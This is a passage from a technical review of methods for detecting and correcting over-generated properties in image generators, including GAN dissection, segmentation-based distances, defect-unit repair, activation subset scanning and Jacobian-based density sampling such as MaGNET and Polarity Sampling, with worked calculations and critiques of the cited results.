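These experiments show that the units help to cause the objects, but they seldom show that the units are the only cause. Nearly half of the tree area remained, for example. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that such scenes always contain it, as with chairs in conference rooms. Another possibility is that 20 units are too few, since 31 units matched tables or parts of them in the dining-room generator, and 65 matched sofas in the living-room generator.

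When the researchers activated twenty door units on a building, the GAN produced a door, especially where there was already a window. Activating them in the sky or on a tree almost never produced one. The effect of the same activations therefore depends on the rest of the network, which is one reason for caution about attributing an output to single neurons, as others later did for copied training images in Stable Diffusion.

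The effect formula divides by the object's normal area so that rare objects can be compared with common ones. This is sensible for studying causes, but it removes the object's rate from the result.

### Counting the missing objects

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, looked for imbalances directly. They ran the segmentation network on 10,000 generated scenes and 10,000 real ones from the training data, and measured the area that each of 336 object classes covered. They summarised the differences with the Fréchet Segmentation Distance,

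FSD = ‖μ_g − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_t − 2(Σ_g Σ_t)^½)

where μ_g and μ_t list the average area of each class in the generated and the training images, and Σ_g and Σ_t contain the variances and covariances of those areas. Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. For a single class the formula reduces to

(μ_g − μ_t)² + (σ_g − σ_t)²

with σ the standard deviation. If beds cover 20% of a real bedroom photograph on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and 15% of a generated one, with a standard deviation of 8, the distance is 25 + 4 = 29. It would also be 29 if the generated beds covered 25%. The FSD measures the size of an imbalance, and one has to compare the classes separately to find its direction.

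Among bedroom generators, the older WGAN-GP had an FSD of 428.4, Progressive GAN 85.2 and StyleGAN 22.6. The FSD between two samples of real bedrooms was 5.57, so even StyleGAN's distance was well above sampling error. WGAN-GP under-generated beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN generated these in about the right amounts but produced too few doors, wardrobes and people. Progressive GAN left out people, cushions, carpets, lamps and several kinds of furniture from bedrooms, and people, cars and fences from churches.

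Every pixel gets exactly one class, so the average areas of the classes add up to a whole image in both the real and the generated set. If people and cushions cover less of the generated images than of the real ones, other classes must cover more. Bau and colleagues mainly discuss the shortages, but their charts also show excesses.

The areas have two weaknesses as a measure of over-generation. An average area can't distinguish a generator that draws too few people from one that draws them too small. The segmentation network also makes mistakes, probably more on bad images. *GAN Dissection* found that the network detected sky, ground and buildings in distorted WGAN-GP bedrooms, so some of WGAN-GP's very large distance may come from wrong labels.

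### Reconstructing real photographs

To see what happens to a missing object in a particular scene, Bau and colleagues took real photographs that contained one and searched for the closest image the generator could make. Searching over latent codes worked badly for a generator with 15 layers, so they split it into early and late layers and searched for activations r that satisfied

late layers(r) ≈ photograph

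Every image that the whole generator can produce comes from some r, so if no r gives the photograph, no latent code does either. The researchers trained another network to estimate the latent code from an image, used that estimate as a starting point, and then adjusted the activations in small steps.

The reconstructions were nearly perfect for images that the generator itself had made, but large human figures and fences disappeared from reconstructions of real photographs. The generator completed the scene as if they had never been there, rather than drawing them badly. Given a photograph of a dining table with a white cloth, a bedroom generator produced what looked like a bed with a white sheet.

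The paper's conclusion that the generator can't draw these objects is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. The search penalises large changes to the activations, so when a person is missing from the result, it shows only that the search found no suitable activations near its starting point. There might be some further away. A generator can also be able to draw an object but do so much too rarely, and the area statistics are better evidence of that.

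Rarity in the training data doesn't fully explain the omissions. The church photographs contained more people than fountains, yet the generator left out people rather than fountains. Bau and colleagues leave the reason open.

Counting outputs revealed these imbalances, while the earlier work on units had explained how the generator makes the objects it does draw. Dissection alone would have trouble finding omissions because it compares units with generated images. If a generator never draws people, no unit can match them. But a missing "person" unit doesn't prove that the generator omits people, since many units may each contribute a little to drawing them.

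### Units that produce visual defects

The reference rate is less of a problem for visual defects. Real photographs of churches don't show half-transparent walls, so any that a generator draws are over-generated. Finding the units that produce such a defect is therefore close to finding the source of an over-generated property.

Bau and colleagues looked at the ten images that most activated each unit and picked out 20 units whose images had obvious defects, which took about ten minutes. They measured the repair with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which applies the FSD's formula to features from an image-recognition network. A lower FID means the images are more similar to real ones. Switching off the 20 units reduced the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units gave 43.17. They tested on images that strongly activated the defect units, so the improvement over all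 outputs is probably smaller.

They also tried an automatic method, scoring each unit by the FID of the 10,000 images, out of 200,000, that activated it most strongly. Half of the 20 worst-scoring units were also among the 20 picked by hand. Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) point out a weakness of this method in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*. One unit of a church generator had the fifth-worst score of 512, although the images that activated it looked natural. A group of images can differ from the training data just because they are all of one kind.

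Tousi and colleagues instead labeled 2,000 generated images by hand as normal or defective, and trained a classifier on them together with real images. They then used Grad-CAM to produce heatmaps of the regions that led the classifier to label an image defective. A unit's defect score is the average IoU between its active region and these heatmaps. Their main method reduced the activations of the highest-scoring units in several successive layers, rather than switching them off completely.

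The table gives the FID of 1,000 defective images from each of three generators before and after correction.

| Correction | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units off | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Units with the worst FID off | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units with the highest defect scores off | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| High-scoring units reduced in several layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
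| For comparison: normal generated images | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

The labels clearly helped, though only slightly for faces. People re-examined 500 corrected images from each generator and judged 54.5% of the churches, 53.0% of the faces and 46.8% of the bedrooms normal.

Tousi and colleagues had also found defects in 16.8% of churches, 38.7% of faces and 40.9% of bedrooms. If the correction repairs 53% of the defective faces and spoils no normal ones, the share of defective faces falls to 0.47 × 38.7% ≈ 18%. Confirming this would require counting defects again in ordinary outputs, including those that had none before the correction.

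Such a count should cover other properties too, because the correction sometimes removed glasses or sunglasses when the defect was in the background. Tousi and colleagues suspect that the classifier had learned to associate glasses with defects. A correction that makes one unwanted property rarer could therefore make the generator produce too few people wearing glasses.

Jeong, Han and Choi (2021), in *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units*, needed neither labels nor real images to find suspect units. They noticed that neurons involved in defects were often active only in a narrow region of latent codes. To measure this, they changed one number of the latent code at a time until the neuron's activation reached zero on each side, or until a fixed limit, and computed the curvature of a parabola through the three points. In the symmetric case, with activation a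 at the original code and zero at a distance w on either side,

curvature = −a / w²

so a region ten times narrower gives a curvature a hundred times larger. They averaged this over all the numbers in the latent code. They think that training shrinks the active region of neurons that make images look fake, and that the remnants produce defects.

Jeong and colleagues took 10,000 images from each of seven generators and selected the 1,000 per generator with the strongest curvature. For six generators, these images scored slightly or clearly lower than random ones on a measure of realism. For the horse generator, the difference was within the variation between random samples. Reducing the suspect units raised the score in five generators but lowered it in the bedroom and church generators, so the signal was better at finding poor images than at repairing them.

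A GAN draws its latent codes at random, so the width of a neuron's active region is related to how often the neuron fires. But the curvature describes only the area around one code, and a neuron may be active in many separate regions, so a narrow peak doesn't show that the defect is rare.

### Attribution graphs and bias repair

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2025), in *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair*, extended this work from units to the connections between them, and from visual defects to demographic bias. They trained a conditional GAN, whose generator receives a label as well as random numbers, on the face datasets CelebA and FairFace. They also applied their method to classifiers that detect toxic online comments.

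Each node of an attribution graph is a channel, weighted by how strongly it affects the score for a class. An edge joins two channels in neighbouring layers if changing the earlier one sufficiently alters the importance of the later one. The method flags channels whose importance correlates with a chosen demographic attribute. It then shifts the latent dimensions thought to control those channels and measures the change in the output. If the change is large enough, training shrinks the weights that feed the flagged channels. In one example, where the generator confused race with lighting, the graph connected early texture channels directly to the demographic attribute.

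One part of the training does measure over-generation. It is a penalty on the difference between generated and real faces,

penalty = ‖average of B over generated faces − average of B over real faces‖²

where B lists demographic attributes. If 70% of the generated faces and 58% of the real ones were women, gender would add 0.12² = 0.0144 to the penalty. This comparison uses the outputs and the training data, and the graph plays no part in it.

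The main result is a 41% reduction in bias, measured differently, as the largest difference between the average outputs for any two demographic groups. This measure ignores how many faces belong to each group, so a generator that draws men 90% of the time can get the same score as one that draws them half the time. The score can also improve just because men's and women's faces become more alike.

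There are also problems with the numbers. The 41% reduction is from 0.070 to 0.041. Mohammad and Bayazıt describe 0.070 as the result without the bias penalty, but in their comparison of models, it is the score of a generator that already had the penalty. The same design without the penalty scored 0.097, which would make the total reduction 58%. Their overall figure for CelebA is 0.037, but their figures for gender, race and age are 0.039, 0.043 and 0.041, which is impossible if the overall figure is the largest difference. They also report FID, an image metric, for text datasets.

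Mohammad and Bayazıt's evidence that attribution graphs can repair bias in an image generator is weak. Their full model added the graphs, the causal tests and the repair step together, and the experiments that removed one component at a time used only the text data, so they don't show how much the graphs contributed to the result for faces.

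## Scanning groups of samples for unusual activations

Group-based subset scanning compares a batch of samples with a set of ordinary ones and searches for a group that shares unusually high activations in the same units. Unlike GAN dissection, which looks for units that match a named object, it doesn't need a named property. Cintas, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Creativity Characterization of Generative Models via Group-based Subset Scanning*, used it to find generated images that people consider creative. They weren't studying over-generation, but a property that a model produces too often might also appear as a group of samples with something in common, so the method could perhaps find excesses that nobody has thought to count.

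### From activations to a score

The scan needs a background, which is a set of samples that the researchers treat as normal. Cintas and colleagues ran 250 latent codes through the generator and recorded the activation of every unit in a hidden layer. They then recorded the same units for the samples under test and converted each test activation into an empirical p-value:

p-value = (1 + number of background activations at least as high) / (1 + number of background samples)

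If 4 of the 250 background samples activate a unit at least as strongly as the test sample does, the p-value is 5/251 ≈ 0.02. If none do, it is 1/251 ≈ 0.004, the lowest possible value. Because the p-value depends only on ranks, the scan can combine units whose activations have very different ranges.

When a test sample comes from the same distribution as the background, its activation is equally likely to take any of the 251 ranks. About 5% of p-values should then be below 0.05, and about 10% below 0.10. Ties disturb this pattern, and they are common in units that often output exactly zero. *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (Rateike, Cintas et al., 2023) therefore chooses a tied activation's p-value at random from the range covered by the tied ranks.

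The scan scores blocks, each consisting of some of the samples and some of the units. If a block contains N p-values and a share r of them is below a threshold α, the Berk–Jones statistic is

BJ = N · [r · ln(r/α) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − r)/(1 − α))]

Take a block of 4 samples and 5 units, which has 20 p-values. With α = 0.05, one of them should be below the threshold by chance. If 6 are, then r = 0.3 and

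BJ = 20 × [0.3 · ln 6 + 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.95)] ≈ 20 × (0.538 − 0.214) ≈ 6.5

If r, the share of p-values below the threshold α, equals α, both logarithms are zero and so is the score. The formula also gives a positive score when there are fewer low p-values than expected, so the scan considers only blocks with more than expected. It tries a range of thresholds and keeps the highest score.

The statistic is a log-likelihood ratio. A score of 6.5 means that the result is about 650 times as likely if each p-value has a 30% chance of falling below the threshold as it is if each has a 5% chance. This assumes that the p-values are independent, but units in the same network seldom are. The score also grows with the size of the block. Two hundred p-values with the same 30% below the threshold score 65, so a modest deviation across many samples can score higher than a large deviation in a single sample.

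### Searching the blocks

M samples have 2^M possible subsets, or about 10³⁰ for 100 samples, before counting the choice of units. The linear-time subset scanning property reduces the number of subsets to check to M.

To see why, we can fix the units and the threshold, then rank the samples by the share of their p-values below the threshold. All groups of three samples contain the same number of p-values, so the highest-scoring group of three is the one with the most p-values below the threshold, which is the top three in the ranking. The same argument works for every group size, so the best group overall must be the top k samples for some k from 1 to M, which leaves only M groups to check.

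Suppose samples A, B, C and D have 3, 2, 1 and 0 low p-values in four chosen units, again with α = 0.05.

| Group | Low p-values | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 4 | 6.8 |
| A, B | 5 of 8 | 9.8 |
| A, B, C | 6 of 12 | 10.0 |
| A, B, C, D | 6 of 16 | 7.9 |

The scan computes four scores and keeps A, B and C. It can skip A with D, because that pair can't score higher than A with B.

It then holds these samples fixed, chooses the best units for them in the same way, and alternates between the two steps until the score stops rising. Each step finds the best choice given the other step's result, but the final block may be only a local optimum.

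The scan always returns the highest-scoring block, even when the data contain nothing unusual. Rateike and colleagues scanned language models as they read statements about cities, 10% of which were false. In one layer of BERT, an older model, one version of the scan flagged 56% of the statements, but only 11% of those were false, hardly more than in a random selection. A block's score is therefore evidence of something unusual only if it exceeds the scores from comparable sets of normal samples.

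### Experiments with creative images

Cintas and colleagues worked mainly with a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE has an encoder that compresses an image into a latent code and a decoder that turns the code back into an image. After training, the decoder can also generate new images from random codes.

For unusual images they relied on Das, Quanz and colleagues (2019), in *Toward A Neuro-inspired Creative Decoder*, who alter the decoder while it generates. Brain-imaging studies had found that brain networks that usually work in opposition are more strongly coupled in creative people. By analogy, Das and colleagues switch on neurons that are inactive for the current image and seldom active on the training data, alongside those already active. They usually switched on five neurons in the decoder's third hidden layer, setting each to twice its highest activation in training. Nine people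 then labelled about 500 images per dataset, some altered and some not, as creative, novel but not creative, neither, or inconclusive.

The scan had to distinguish groups containing some creative images from groups of only ordinary ones. The measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen group with creative images scores higher than a randomly chosen group without them. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The handwritten digits come from MNIST, the clothing from Fashion-MNIST, and the paintings from ArtGAN, a GAN trained on artworks. The paintings had no creativity labels, so the scan had to detect altered outputs instead.

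| Images | What the scan read | Groups, 50% creative or altered | Groups, 10% creative | Single images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Pixels | 0.971 | 0.791 | 0.255 |
| | Activations | 0.991 | 0.972 | 0.531 |
| Clothing | Pixels | 0.952 | 0.743 | 0.381 |
| | Activations | 0.990 | 0.962 | 0.596 |
| Digits and clothing | Pixels | 0.921 | 0.713 | 0.490 |
| | Activations | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.626 |
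| Paintings | Pixels | 0.762 | – | 0.504 |
| | Activations, layer 1 | 0.905 | – | 0.571 |
| | Activations, layer 2 | 0.913 | – | 0.528 |

Activations gave better results than pixels in every group test, with the largest advantage when only 10% of the images were creative. With single images, the activation scores were close to chance. The pixel score for single digits was 0.255, well below chance, which means creative digits usually scored lower than ordinary ones. Reversing that ranking would give 0.745, which is higher than the activation score for single digits.

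A rough calculation shows why an alteration is hard to detect in a single image. In a layer of 1,000 units, an ordinary image has about 50 p-values below 0.05 by chance. The highest-scoring block at that threshold consists of exactly those units, and each adds ln 20 ≈ 3 to the score, for a total of about 150. Five more unusual units raise the score to about 165, but the chance count varies by about 14 in either direction even if the units are independent, so the extra five are hard to distinguish from chance variation. Scanning a group helps because the chance values mostly occur in different units in different images, while the alteration draws on the same pool of neurons, so altered images can share unusual units.

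Cintas and colleagues also asked ten volunteers about three sets of eleven paintings that the scan had helped to select. On average, 78% of the images in a set were rated creative by more than five volunteers. This is not the rate at which the volunteers agreed with one another. With 33 images, the figure's margin of error is about 14 percentage points. The volunteers compared each image with an original but didn't rate a set that the scan had rejected, so the study can't show that selected images seem more creative than others.

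### The altered neurons

These results are weak evidence that the scan would find unusual outputs of other kinds. The alteration raises rarely active neurons to twice their training maximum, and the background comes from training samples, so in the altered layer these neurons exceed every background activation and get the lowest possible p-value. Cintas and colleagues don't say which layer of the VAE they scanned. In later layers the effect is less direct, but abnormal inputs probably produce abnormal activations there too. The design also favours scanning activations over scanning pixels, because the researchers created the difference in the activations.

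The human labels don't solve this problem, because a detector that responded only to the alteration would separate images labeled "creative" from those labeled "neither" quite well. Raters called 39% of altered digits creative, compared with 10% of ordinary ones, and labeled 11% of altered digits and 85% of ordinary ones "neither". In a pool with equal numbers of altered and ordinary digits, about 80% of the "creative" images would therefore be altered, compared with 11% of the "neither" images.

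A better test would use the images labelled novel but not creative, which the 2021 version of the paper defines as different from the training data but not apparently meaningful or useful. Half of the altered digits and 3% of the ordinary ones got this label. If the scan could distinguish these altered digits from the creative ones, it would be detecting more than the alteration. The test sets did not include them, only creative images, images in the "neither" category and ordinary decoder output.

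Over-generation is also a different kind of problem from an altered digit, which is unusual by itself. A face generator that draws too many women may draw each of them with the same activations it would use if it drew fewer. In that case, only the proportion of women is wrong, and the scan can detect this only by comparing it with the proportion in the background. Sreelatha and colleagues use rare firing to help find attributes that a model seldom shows, but an over-generated property is likely to involve units that fire often.

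### Aiming the scan at one property

A researcher can aim the scan at a chosen property by using a background of samples that lack it. Rateike and colleagues did this using true statements as the background. *Calibrated Nonparametric Scan Statistics for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Graphs* (2022) describes a similar requirement for scans of networks, where the p-values come from past data with no anomalous patterns. For a face generator, the background could be images of men and the test set images of women. The scan would then return units that are more active for women's faces.

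The original scan looks only for unusually high activations, so it would miss units that a property makes less active. Rateike and colleagues ran separate scans for high and low activations and combined the results. In a late layer of OPT, a language model from Facebook, 69% of the statements flagged by the combined scan were false, compared with 10% of all the statements tested. The scan found 42% of the false statements, and its precision varied a lot between test sets.

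The choice of background can greatly change the result. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) scanned the 4,096 units in the last layer of the language model Llama 3 as it processed statements typical of people with particular traits. When the background consisted of statements that don't fit an agreeable person, 99.7% of the statements selected by the scan were agreeable ones. When it consisted of statements typical of the other personality traits, the share fell to 41.9%. For neuroticism, the same change of background lowered the share only from 95.4% to 90.3%.

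One possible explanation is that the scan for agreeableness relied on units that respond to flattering self-descriptions in general. Statements from open, conscientious or extraverted people also activate these units, so the units no longer look unusual when those statements are in the background. Neurotic statements are less flattering and easier to tell apart from agreeable ones. The first kind of scan selected 312 of the 4,096 units for all five personality traits, and this overlap is consistent with the explanation.

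Even a well-aimed scan only locates the property and doesn't measure how often the model generates it. Cintas, Rateike and colleagues gave Llama 3 written statements to read, so their results don't show how often it writes agreeable replies. For a face generator, separating men's faces from women's requires labels, and labels on a random sample of outputs are already enough to count how many faces are men's and how many are women's.

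### Choosing the background

Imagine a face generator that draws women 70% of the time, and a unit whose activation is higher for every woman's face than for any man's. If half of the background faces are women, every woman in the test set has a p-value below about 0.5 and every man has one above it. A test set of 100 generated faces would have 70 p-values below 0.5 where 50 are expected, and for this unit the whole set scores

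100 × [0.7 · ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.5)] ≈ 8.2

If the background instead comes from the generator's own output, which is 70% women, the women's p-values range from 0 to 0.7, so about 50 of the 70 are below 0.5. This is the expected number, so the score is zero. The scan misses the excess of women because the background has the same excess.

Letting the scan choose among the samples doesn't help. With the balanced background and α = 0.5, it would select all 70 women, for a score of 70 · ln 2 ≈ 49. If the generator had produced only 50 women, the scan would select those 50 and score about 35. Finding a block of women therefore doesn't show an excess. The excess appears only in the higher score, which in this example is just the number of women multiplied by a constant.

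The VAE experiments avoided part of this problem because their background came from training samples, so it roughly followed the proportions in the training data. A GAN usually has no encoder to turn training images into latent codes, so its own random output is the easiest background to collect.

A balanced background would correct the comparison for a known property. The researcher could label generated faces and pick 125 women and 125 men, or whatever proportions the chosen reference requires. Drawing 250 faces at random from a balanced source is less exact, since the share of women could easily be 6 points too high or too low. Balancing requires a named property and a way to label it, so it gives up the scan's main advantage. It also leaves all other properties at the generator's rates, and those properties could be over-generated too. If one sample in 1,000 should show a property, a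 background of 250 will most likely contain no example of it.

Real images provide a reference without labels. *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content* (2021) describes a scan of a GAN's discriminator with real images as the background and generated ones as the test set. The discriminator accepts both kinds of image as input. Using the generator's activations instead would require reconstructing the real images with the generator, as Bau and colleagues did, and the background would lack some of the objects that the generator tends to omit. With either network, the scan would also respond to visual defects and any other differences between generated and real images, so a high score wouldn't show that the proportions are wrong.

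A more direct remedy is to scan the outputs' properties. In *Domain-agnostic and Multi-level Evaluation of Generative Models*, Tadesse, Ogallo and colleagues (2023) mixed 10,000 molecules from a generator called GCPN with 10,000 from its training data, and searched for combinations of properties that were especially common among the generated ones. They maximised a score equivalent to the Berk–Jones formula, where r is the share of a group's molecules that came from the generator and α is replaced by the expected share, here 50%.

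The search found a group of 5,228 light molecules that dissolve more readily in oil than in water, of which 88.8% were generated. That means about 4,640 of the 10,000 generated molecules belonged to the group, compared with about 590 of the 10,000 from the training data, so

R = 0.464 / 0.059 ≈ 7.9

Finding this excess did not require activations. Selecting a group because it is extreme tends to exaggerate its ratio, but the exaggeration should be small here because the group contains thousands of molecules.

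Tadesse and colleagues also used a second generator, GraphAF, as the reference. In an equal mixture of molecules from GraphAF and GCPN, GraphAF produced 87.8% of those with low drug-likeness scores. This comparison doesn't show whether GraphAF makes too many of these molecules or GCPN too few, and it wouldn't reveal an excess that both generators share. The search for groups was automatic but covered only six properties they had chosen beforehand, such as weight, solubility and drug-likeness, so it couldn't detect an excess of a ring or chemical group that none of the six reflects.

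## Reading sample density from the geometry of a generator

Subset scanning needs a background to identify unusual activations. A generator's Jacobian measures how strongly the network stretches its latent space, so we can use it to find where outputs crowd together, without needing a background or labels. Samples are dense around an image if a wide range of latent codes produces nearly that same image, and sparse where a small change in the code changes the image a lot.

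### Density from the Jacobian

The Jacobian J at a latent code z contains the derivative of every number in the image with respect to every number in the code. For a code of d numbers and an image of D numbers, it has D rows and d columns. The generator turns a tiny cube of codes around z, with volume v, into a tiny patch on the surface of possible images, with volume

v · √det(JᵀJ)

The square root equals the product of J's singular values, which are the stretching factors along d perpendicular directions. If d is 2 and the generator stretches one direction by 2 and the other by 3, areas grow by a factor of 6.

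The patch contains exactly the images made from the cube, so both have the same probability. With p_z for the density of codes and p_x for the density of images on the surface,

p_x(x) · v · √det(JᵀJ) = p_z(z) · v

and therefore

p_x(x) = p_z(z) / √det(JᵀJ)

The formula requires that J has full rank, so the generator doesn't flatten any direction completely, and that no two codes give the same image. *MaGNET* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2022) derives it for networks built from piecewise linear operations such as ReLU. These networks divide the latent space into regions, and J is constant within each. The formula also applies to smooth generators that meet the same conditions. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) notes that the images from such generators form a smooth d-dimensional surface when J has full rank. If the codes come from a Gaussian, p_z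 also varies, so the Jacobian alone doesn't determine the density.

The formula can miss over-generation even when no two codes give exactly the same image. Suppose that ten separate regions of codes all produce almost the same face. If the ten versions differ by a few pixels, they still count as different images, and the Jacobian in each region may look ordinary. Yet the generator draws that face ten times as often as a face with only one such region.

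Suppose a one-dimensional generator takes a code drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and has slope 1 for codes up to 0.5 and slope 4 above that. Codes from 0 to 0.5 give outputs from 0 to 0.5, and codes from 0.5 to 1 give outputs from 0.5 to 2.5. Half the samples therefore fall in the first fifth of the output range. The density is the reciprocal of the slope, so it is 1 in that fifth and 1/4 = 0.25 in the rest.

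To even this out, we can draw codes with a probability proportional to the slope. The two halves then get weights of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 4 = 2, or 20% and 80% of the samples. The density is 0.20/0.5 = 0.4 in the first part and 0.80/2 = 0.4 in the second.

### Even coverage with MaGNET

MaGNET applies this reweighting to a trained image generator. It

1. draws a large number N of codes uniformly from the latent space;
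2. computes the Jacobian at each code and multiplies its singular values;
3. draws the required number of codes from this pool, with replacement and with probability proportional to these products;
4. runs the generator on the chosen codes.

The network's weights stay the same, so only the sampling changes the outputs, as with the sampler settings of diffusion models. Humayun and colleagues found that a pool of 250,000 codes was large enough for StyleGAN2. Computing the Jacobians takes about five seconds each, or two weeks in total on one graphics card, but it only has to be done once per generator. To reduce the computation, they projected each image onto 256 random directions and kept only the largest singular values, such as the top 30. The sampling weight is a product of these values, so if each of 30 values is 10% larger in one region than in another, the weight is 1.1³⁰ ≈ 17 times as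 large. A small part of the pool can therefore supply most of the final sample.

Two experiments on handwritten digits support the method. In the first, Humayun and colleagues took 10,000 real digits and counted the generated ones within a fixed distance of each. With ordinary sampling, some real digits had hundreds of generated neighbours and others had few, whereas with MaGNET the counts stayed at about a dozen or below. In the second, they trained a VAE on images of the digit 8 in which they had deliberately made cyan too common. MaGNET made the colours nearly even, except around red. The training data had so few images in that range that the VAE hadn't learned to generate them properly, and MaGNET couldn't correct this because it only reweights the codes given to the generator.

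The best-known result concerns the gender balance of faces from StyleGAN2, trained on the Flickr photographs in the FFHQ dataset. StyleGAN2 uses one network to turn the latent code into a "style" vector and a second to turn that vector into an image, so MaGNET can spread samples evenly over either style vectors or images. Spreading them evenly over style vectors lowered the share of women from 67% to 60%. Measured against an even split, the over-generation ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.20. The paper's headline figure, a 41.2% decrease in gender bias, is the fall in the gap between women and men from 34 percentage points to 20. Spreading samples evenly over images mainly increased the variety of accessories and other physical attributes.

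Humayun and colleagues used gender labels from a Microsoft face-analysis service and didn't correct for its errors, which could amount to several points, as in the tests by Teo and colleagues. The charts of facial attributes cover 5,000 faces. If each method had that many independent faces, the margin of error for the 7-point change would be about 2 points, but MaGNET can pick the same code repeatedly, so its faces aren't fully independent. The comparison uses an even split as its reference, not the share of women in FFHQ, so it can't show whether StyleGAN2 had amplified an imbalance in its training data.

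### Equal volumes and equal shares

Even coverage gives two groups equal shares only if they occupy equal volumes, as Humayun and colleagues point out. They expected this to hold roughly in StyleGAN2's style space, but their result suggests otherwise. If the coverage really was even, women's faces occupy about 60% of the volume. Their average density under ordinary sampling, relative to men's, was then

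(67/60) / (33/40) ≈ 1.35

so women's faces were somewhat more crowded than men's. Calculating this ratio requires the gender labels that already gave the 67%.

Density can be a very misleading measure of balance, even in the one-dimensional generator. Suppose that the first half of its codes produces women's faces and the second half men's, and that the women's faces are four times as dense. Exactly half of the outputs are women, but evening out the density would reduce their share to 20%.

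Even coverage can also make visual defects more common. Real images often form separate clusters, but a continuous generator has to pass through the gap between them. Training confines this crossing to a thin slice of the latent space, which the generator stretches greatly, so few ordinary samples land in the gap. Suppose 1% of codes lie in such a slice with slope 100, and the rest have slope 1. The slice gets a weight of 0.01 × 100 = 1 and all other codes together get 0.99, so MaGNET would take about half of its samples from the gap. The effect in real generators seems much smaller. Humayun and colleagues saw few abnormal images overall, although a generator of celebrity faces did produce more images that were not celebrity faces. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) describes it as an open question whether trained generators approximate the real surface of images well enough for this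 kind of sampling.

Evenly spread samples also don't reproduce the training data, which are themselves unevenly spread. When Humayun and colleagues mixed MaGNET faces into ordinary StyleGAN2 output, they got the best FID, 2.66, with only 4.1% of the mixture coming from MaGNET. The FID without any MaGNET faces was 2.74.

### Polarity Sampling

*Polarity Sampling* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2022) generalises MaGNET by raising the weights to a power ρ, called the polarity. If s is the product of the singular values at a code, the probability of drawing that code and the resulting density of images are

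p_z ∝ s^ρ and p_x ∝ s^(ρ−1)

For the one-dimensional generator, this gives:

| ρ | Samples in the first fifth of the output range | Density there, relative to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 80% | 16 |
| 0 | 50% | 4 |
| 1 | 20% | 1 |
| 2 | 6% | 0.25 |

Setting ρ = 0 gives ordinary sampling if the codes are uniform, and setting ρ = 1 gives even coverage. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* describes ρ = 0 as uniform sampling, which is true of the codes but not of the images. Negative values concentrate samples in the densest regions, the modes. Values between 0 and 1 reduce the crowding there, and the originally sparse regions become denser than the others only when ρ is above 1. In practice the weights are approximate, because the method again keeps only the largest singular values. According to the supplement to *Polarity Sampling* (2022), using more singular values strengthened the effect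 of ρ, up to about 50 values.

One check uses NVAE, a large VAE, rather than the Jacobian to estimate how likely an image is. As ρ increased from −5 to 5, the average negative log-likelihood of generated digits rose at every step, from 0.030 to 0.051 bits per dimension. Higher values mean less likely images, so raising ρ moved the samples in the intended direction.

Strongly negative polarity makes the modes visible. BigGAN generates images of a requested kind, such as a particular breed of dog, and its modes showed the animal with almost no background. The modes of a StyleGAN3 model trained on animal faces were young animals with smooth textures. A researcher can look through these pictures for properties, such as plain backgrounds, to label and count in ordinary outputs.

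A property that is common among the modes may not prove over-generated when the outputs are counted. The modes of an NVAE trained on coloured digits were mostly ones, which, according to the supplement, lie close together because few of their pixels vary. A group's average density is its share of the outputs divided by its share of the volume. If ones make up 10% of the outputs, as they should in a set with equal numbers of each digit, but fill 1% of the volume, their density is 10/1 = 10, against 90/99 ≈ 0.9 for all other digits. Ones would then be 11 times as dense as the other digits without being over-generated.

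The densest region may also contain very few of the outputs. If a generator has slope 0.001 for one code in a thousand and slope 1 for the rest, the images from those rare codes are packed a thousand times as densely as the others but make up only 0.1% of the total. Very negative polarity would select almost only these images, which would poorly represent what users see.

*Diverse Rare Sample Generation with Pretrained GANs* (2024) points out that getting many rare images is difficult in practice because it requires first computing the Jacobians for a very large pool of codes.

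### The choice of distance

Density is probability per unit of volume, and volume depends on how we measure distance between images. In pixel space, replacing the background of a portrait may move the image further than replacing a woman's face with a man's. Distances in latent space are no better, because the generator distorts them, as *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* explains. In the one-dimensional example, someone who considered differences in the first fifth of the output range four times as important could stretch that part by a factor of 4. The density would then be the same everywhere, even though the generator and its outputs hadn't changed.

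*Polarity Sampling* measured stretching in pixel space, in the space of StyleGAN's style vectors, and in the feature spaces of two image-recognition networks, VGG and Inception. It searched for the value of ρ that gave the lowest FID.

| Generator | FID at ρ = 0 | Space | ρ | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, churches | 3.97 | VGG | 0.001 | 3.94 |
| | | Pixels | −0.001 | 3.92 |
| StyleGAN2, cats | 6.49 | Pixels | 0.01 | 6.44 |
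| | | Style | −0.1 | 6.39 |
| StyleGAN2, faces | 2.74 | Pixels | 0.01 | 2.66 |
| | | Inception | 0.01 | 2.57 |
| StyleGAN3, faces | 2.88 | VGG | −0.01 | 2.71 |

For cats, the match to the training data improved when samples were spread out slightly more in pixel space, but also when they were concentrated more in style space, so the same generator's samples seem too concentrated by one measure of distance and too spread out by the other. The differences for churches and cats are small, and some of the improvement may be chance, because the researchers chose ρ by the same score they report. The larger gain for StyleGAN2's faces in Inception space is less surprising, since FID compares Inception features.

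### Local geometry in diffusion models

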